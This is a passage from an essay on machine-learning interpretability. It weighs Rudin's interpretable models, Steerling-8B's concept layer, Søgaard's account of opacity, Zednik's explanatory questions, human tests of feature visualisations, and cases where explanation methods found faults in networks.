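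The claim is least secure for images, text and biological data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that models simple enough to read cannot solve many real problems. It also reports an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives patients the best average results, even if it is opaque. If a network would save more lives than any readable model, Rudin's case for the readable model becomes much harder to make. She accepts that such applications may exist but says she has not encountered one.

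For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of other sparrows. The answer is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. But an ordinary deep network still determines what counts as similar, so only the final step is easy to understand.

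Steerling-8B makes a similar trade-off in a language model. To measure the loss in performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model with and without the layer of named concepts, using amounts of computation that ranged over three orders of magnitude. They report that the layer caused a small loss that stayed fixed as scale increased. This is better evidence than the comparison with other companies' models, which differ in many ways besides interpretability, but it comes from the company that makes Steerling-8B.

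What the company means by "inherently interpretable" is also narrower than what Rudin has in mind. Suppose the score for the next word is 5, of which 3 comes from the concept "sports", 1 from "weekend plans" and 1 from no named concept. Madsen and colleagues set five conditions:

- The concepts have to be part of the calculation that produces the score.
- Removing "sports" has to lower the score by about 3, as the explanation predicts.
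- Training has to have prepared the model for such changes.
- The label "sports" has to describe what that part of the model encodes.
- The named concepts have to account for a large enough share of the score.

The additive layer meets the first two conditions by design. The third also addresses an old problem with attribution, the lack of a sensible baseline for text. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so its marker for a hidden word is a familiar input and a better baseline than an embedding of zeros. But Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable. Someone who learns that "sports" contributed 3 still doesn't know how the billions of parameters before that layer identified the text as being about sports.

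### Where the opacity comes from

Smaller summaries are the right remedy for a network's opacity if size is the only cause, but if missing labels or nonlinear functions are to blame, researchers should work on those instead. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tries to settle which cause is responsible by separating two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and *training-opaque* if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters.

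Søgaard considers five properties that people have blamed for making models opaque. He tests each one by adding it to a small model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values that vary smoothly | No | No |
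| Nonlinearity: bends such as ReLU | No | No |
| Instrumentality: parameters with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: learning from small batches in a certain order | No | Yes, unless any order gives the same result |

The two-input network supports the first column. It is easy to read even though it has continuous values, a bend and an unlabelled hidden node. Conversely, a simple classifier that adds up evidence from individual words becomes hard to follow if a review contains thousands of them. A reader can use the explanation "these eight words outweigh those four", but not one that lists thousands of words on each side.

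Training-opacity hardly depends on a network's size. Even a network with two parameters can depend on the order of thousands of training examples, and developers often don't record that order. Attribution maps, concept whitening and counterfactual tests give information about the finished network, so they don't reduce training-opacity. Steerling-8B can retrieve training documents similar to an output, but its developers say the similarity doesn't show that those documents caused the output.

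Søgaard's test can't detect a property that matters only in combination with size. For example, a decision tree with about a million endpoints might take 20 yes-or-no questions to reach each decision. The whole tree is too big to take in, but a person can follow any one decision if the questions are about things like age and income. If every question were about an unnamed mixture of inputs, even one decision would be baffling. Missing labels therefore do a great deal of harm in a large network, even though they do none in a five-parameter one. Søgaard replies to objections of this kind that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, however many of the other properties it has. This shows that size is necessary in the cases he knows of, but it doesn't rule out that labels matter in big models, which the case for concept whitening depends on.

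His remedy for inference-opacity is to look for a smaller model a that imitates the original model o:

minimise over a: Σi ℓ( a(xi), o(xi) ) + λ · (number of nonzero parameters in a)

Here ℓ measures the difference between the two outputs for the input xi, and λ sets the penalty for each parameter. Raising λ makes the summary shorter but less accurate. For example, researchers can often remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000, far too many to read. Søgaard places saliency maps at the other extreme because they are easy to grasp but unreliable.

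The formula makes the trade-off precise, but it has the same weakness as ProPublica's model of COMPAS. Because the formula compares only outputs, a summary can score perfectly on the available data while using the wrong inputs.

Søgaard also compares networks with people. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Eric arrives with bushy eyebrows and breathing problems, she diagnoses sleep apnea. She may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and nobody can rerun her judgement without them. With a network, a hospital could change the eyebrows in the picture and see whether the diagnosis changed, so an opaque network is easier to investigate than a person for this kind of question.

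### Explanations for different people

The hospital's test of the eyebrows would satisfy Eric, but it wouldn't help an engineer repair the network. Zednik builds a general account on this point, starting from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all its relevant elements. The same loan system can therefore be transparent to a clerk but opaque to a regulator.

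To sort out what each person needs, Zednik borrows four questions from the neuroscientist David Marr:

- *What* does the system do? The answer describes which outputs it gives for which inputs.
- *Why* does it do that? The answer identifies the pattern in the world that the system is tracking, such as a link between low income and unpaid loans.
- *How* does it do it? The answer gives the steps between input and output.
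- *Where* does it happen? The answer locates those steps in the hardware.

Clerks who enter data mostly need to know what the system does. Applicants and regulators ask why it does it, to find out whether it relies on something legitimate. Engineers ask how it works, and sometimes where in the system something happens, because they have to change it.

Zednik thinks attribution maps can answer "what" and "why" questions. His example is a set of layer-wise relevance propagation maps for handwritten digits, whose highlighted pixels look like the digits. He takes this as evidence that the network labels an image "2" because it shows a 2. But the basic propagation rule has the same problem with black backgrounds as gradient × input, so the digit would tend to stand out even if the network's parameters were random. Zednik's framework is useful for identifying which question a map is supposed to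 answer, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether the answer is correct.

For "how" questions, he looks for *feature detectors* and sets three requirements that are useful for judging a whitened node. A detector must respond reliably to its feature, be the only part of the network that responds that way, and affect the output. Purity scores measure how reliably a node responds, and shuffling its activations shows whether it affects the output. The leakage experiments show that the second requirement can fail, because other nodes may carry the same information. A whitened node can therefore be a useful sign of a concept without being the network's only detector for it.

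Some calculations may have no single detector. Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that worked out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. One method is to finish each bracket before using it, so the intermediate value after reading the 3 would be 2 − 3 = −1. Another is to keep a running total and flip the signs as needed, which would give 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at that point. The researchers trained a second network to read these intermediate values from the activations of the whole hidden layer, and the results fitted the running total better. This offers an answer to how the first network calculates, which no map of the input could have given. As with the leakage tests, though, the first network may never use the values the second can read, and only an intervention could show whether it does.

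Counterfactual explanations are harder to place in this scheme. An applicant who learns that £5,000 more income would have changed the decision has a precise answer to "what". But she may want to know why, meaning whether income at that level has anything to do with repaying loans. She can't learn that from the counterfactual, because it would be just as true of a badly designed system.

### Testing explanations on people

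An explanation that gives someone understanding should let them predict something new. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this for individual channels of an image network. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a square patch. One copy had the patch where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where the reduction was smallest. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

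Before choosing, most participants saw nine pictures meant to show what the channel responds to. Some saw synthetic images, made by adjusting pixels to activate the channel as strongly as possible. Other groups saw the real photographs that activated it most, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. A control group saw no pictures. Each group had 50 online participants, and two of the researchers also took the test in every condition.

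| Pictures shown | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Real photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The pictures raised people's accuracy by about seven percentage points, and the kind of picture made little difference. The control group could beat chance because channels often respond to the main object in a photograph. Always choosing the copy that hides less of that object gave the right answer 63% of the time.

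This matters for concept whitening because researchers commonly judge a whitened node by looking at the photographs that activate it most. People who saw such photographs in this experiment felt able to choose which part of a new photograph mattered, but they were wrong a third of the time. Some channels, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, were much easier than others. The experiment used channels from an ordinary network, so people might do better with nodes trained to match a concept. It also used patches of only one size, which may not have covered the important part exactly.

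People did even worse with saliency maps in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, where they barely beat random guessing.

The tests of Steerling-8B's concepts were more encouraging, but they tested something else. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that were unusually common in documents about it:

lift = (frequency of the word in text about the concept) / (frequency of the word in all text)

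A word that makes up 2% of the text about a concept and 0.1% of all text has a lift of 20. Nine people looked at word lists based on lift for 100 concepts and suggested names for the concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their 303 responses and were incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Names written by a language model scored about as well as those written by people, and both scored far above deliberately wrong names.

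The study is good evidence that many of the 33,000 concepts make sense to people. But the word lists came from labelled documents, and the developers made the labels before training Steerling-8B. The study therefore tests the library of concepts, but it doesn't test whether the part of the network labelled "sports" responds to sports. To test that, people would have to predict what the model does when someone changes that part.

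### Faults the methods have found

The best argument for these methods is that engineers have used them to find real faults. Integrated Gradients revealed a flaw in the chemistry network's architecture, concept vectors showed that a network had linked aprons with women, and a counterfactual picture showed that the classifier had mistaken flowers for a bee.

Researchers have also used their findings to repair networks. Zednik describes a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues examined networks that generate pictures of scenes such as churches. They identified the nodes responsible for unwanted patches of texture and switched those nodes off, which removed the patches without spoiling the rest of the picture. They could add or remove trees in the same way. The researchers did not need a full account of the network, and the improved pictures were direct evidence that they had found the right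 nodes.

These successes are compatible with the poor results in general tests of faithfulness, because a method can help find faults without being right every time. Suppose maps of 1,000 photographs point to 20 suspicious cues, but the network uses only two of them. An engineer can edit each cue out of some photographs, rerun the network, and discard the 18 false alarms. She doesn't have to search through every possible cue. But if the maps had shown nothing suspicious, she could not have concluded that the network was sound, because an unreliable method can also miss faults.

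Rudin, who wants people to stop explaining black boxes, describes a case in which even an imperfect explanation would have helped. Researchers found that a network for detecting pneumonia was responding to the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She writes that the problem would not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". This is a significant concession given her position, but it is a hypothetical claim and doesn't document an explanation succeeding.

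*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* gives a fuller account of how researchers discovered the fault. The network did very well until they tested it on images from elsewhere, when its performance collapsed. It had learned to recognise a machine from an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. The test showed that something was wrong, but not what it was. A map that highlighted the corner of the image could have helped someone find the cause, but only if they knew what the word in the corner meant.

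According to Søgaard, the philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes internal opacity, which concerns how a network works, from external opacity, which concerns how it models the data. More broadly, she thinks that weak evidence for the link between a model and the world limits our understanding more than the model's opacity does. Even if the pneumonia network had been a single, completely transparent rule, "predict high risk if the image says 'portable'", doctors would still have needed to know which patients get portable X-rays to see why the rule worked in one hospital and might fail in the next.

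A cue that nobody recognises is harder to judge. Suppose an accurate attribution map shows that a network relies on a faint texture near the edge of the lung. The texture could be an early sign of disease that doctors have overlooked, or a mark left by one hospital's equipment. The network's parameters and activations could be the same in either case, so doctors would have to look for the texture in patients from other hospitals.
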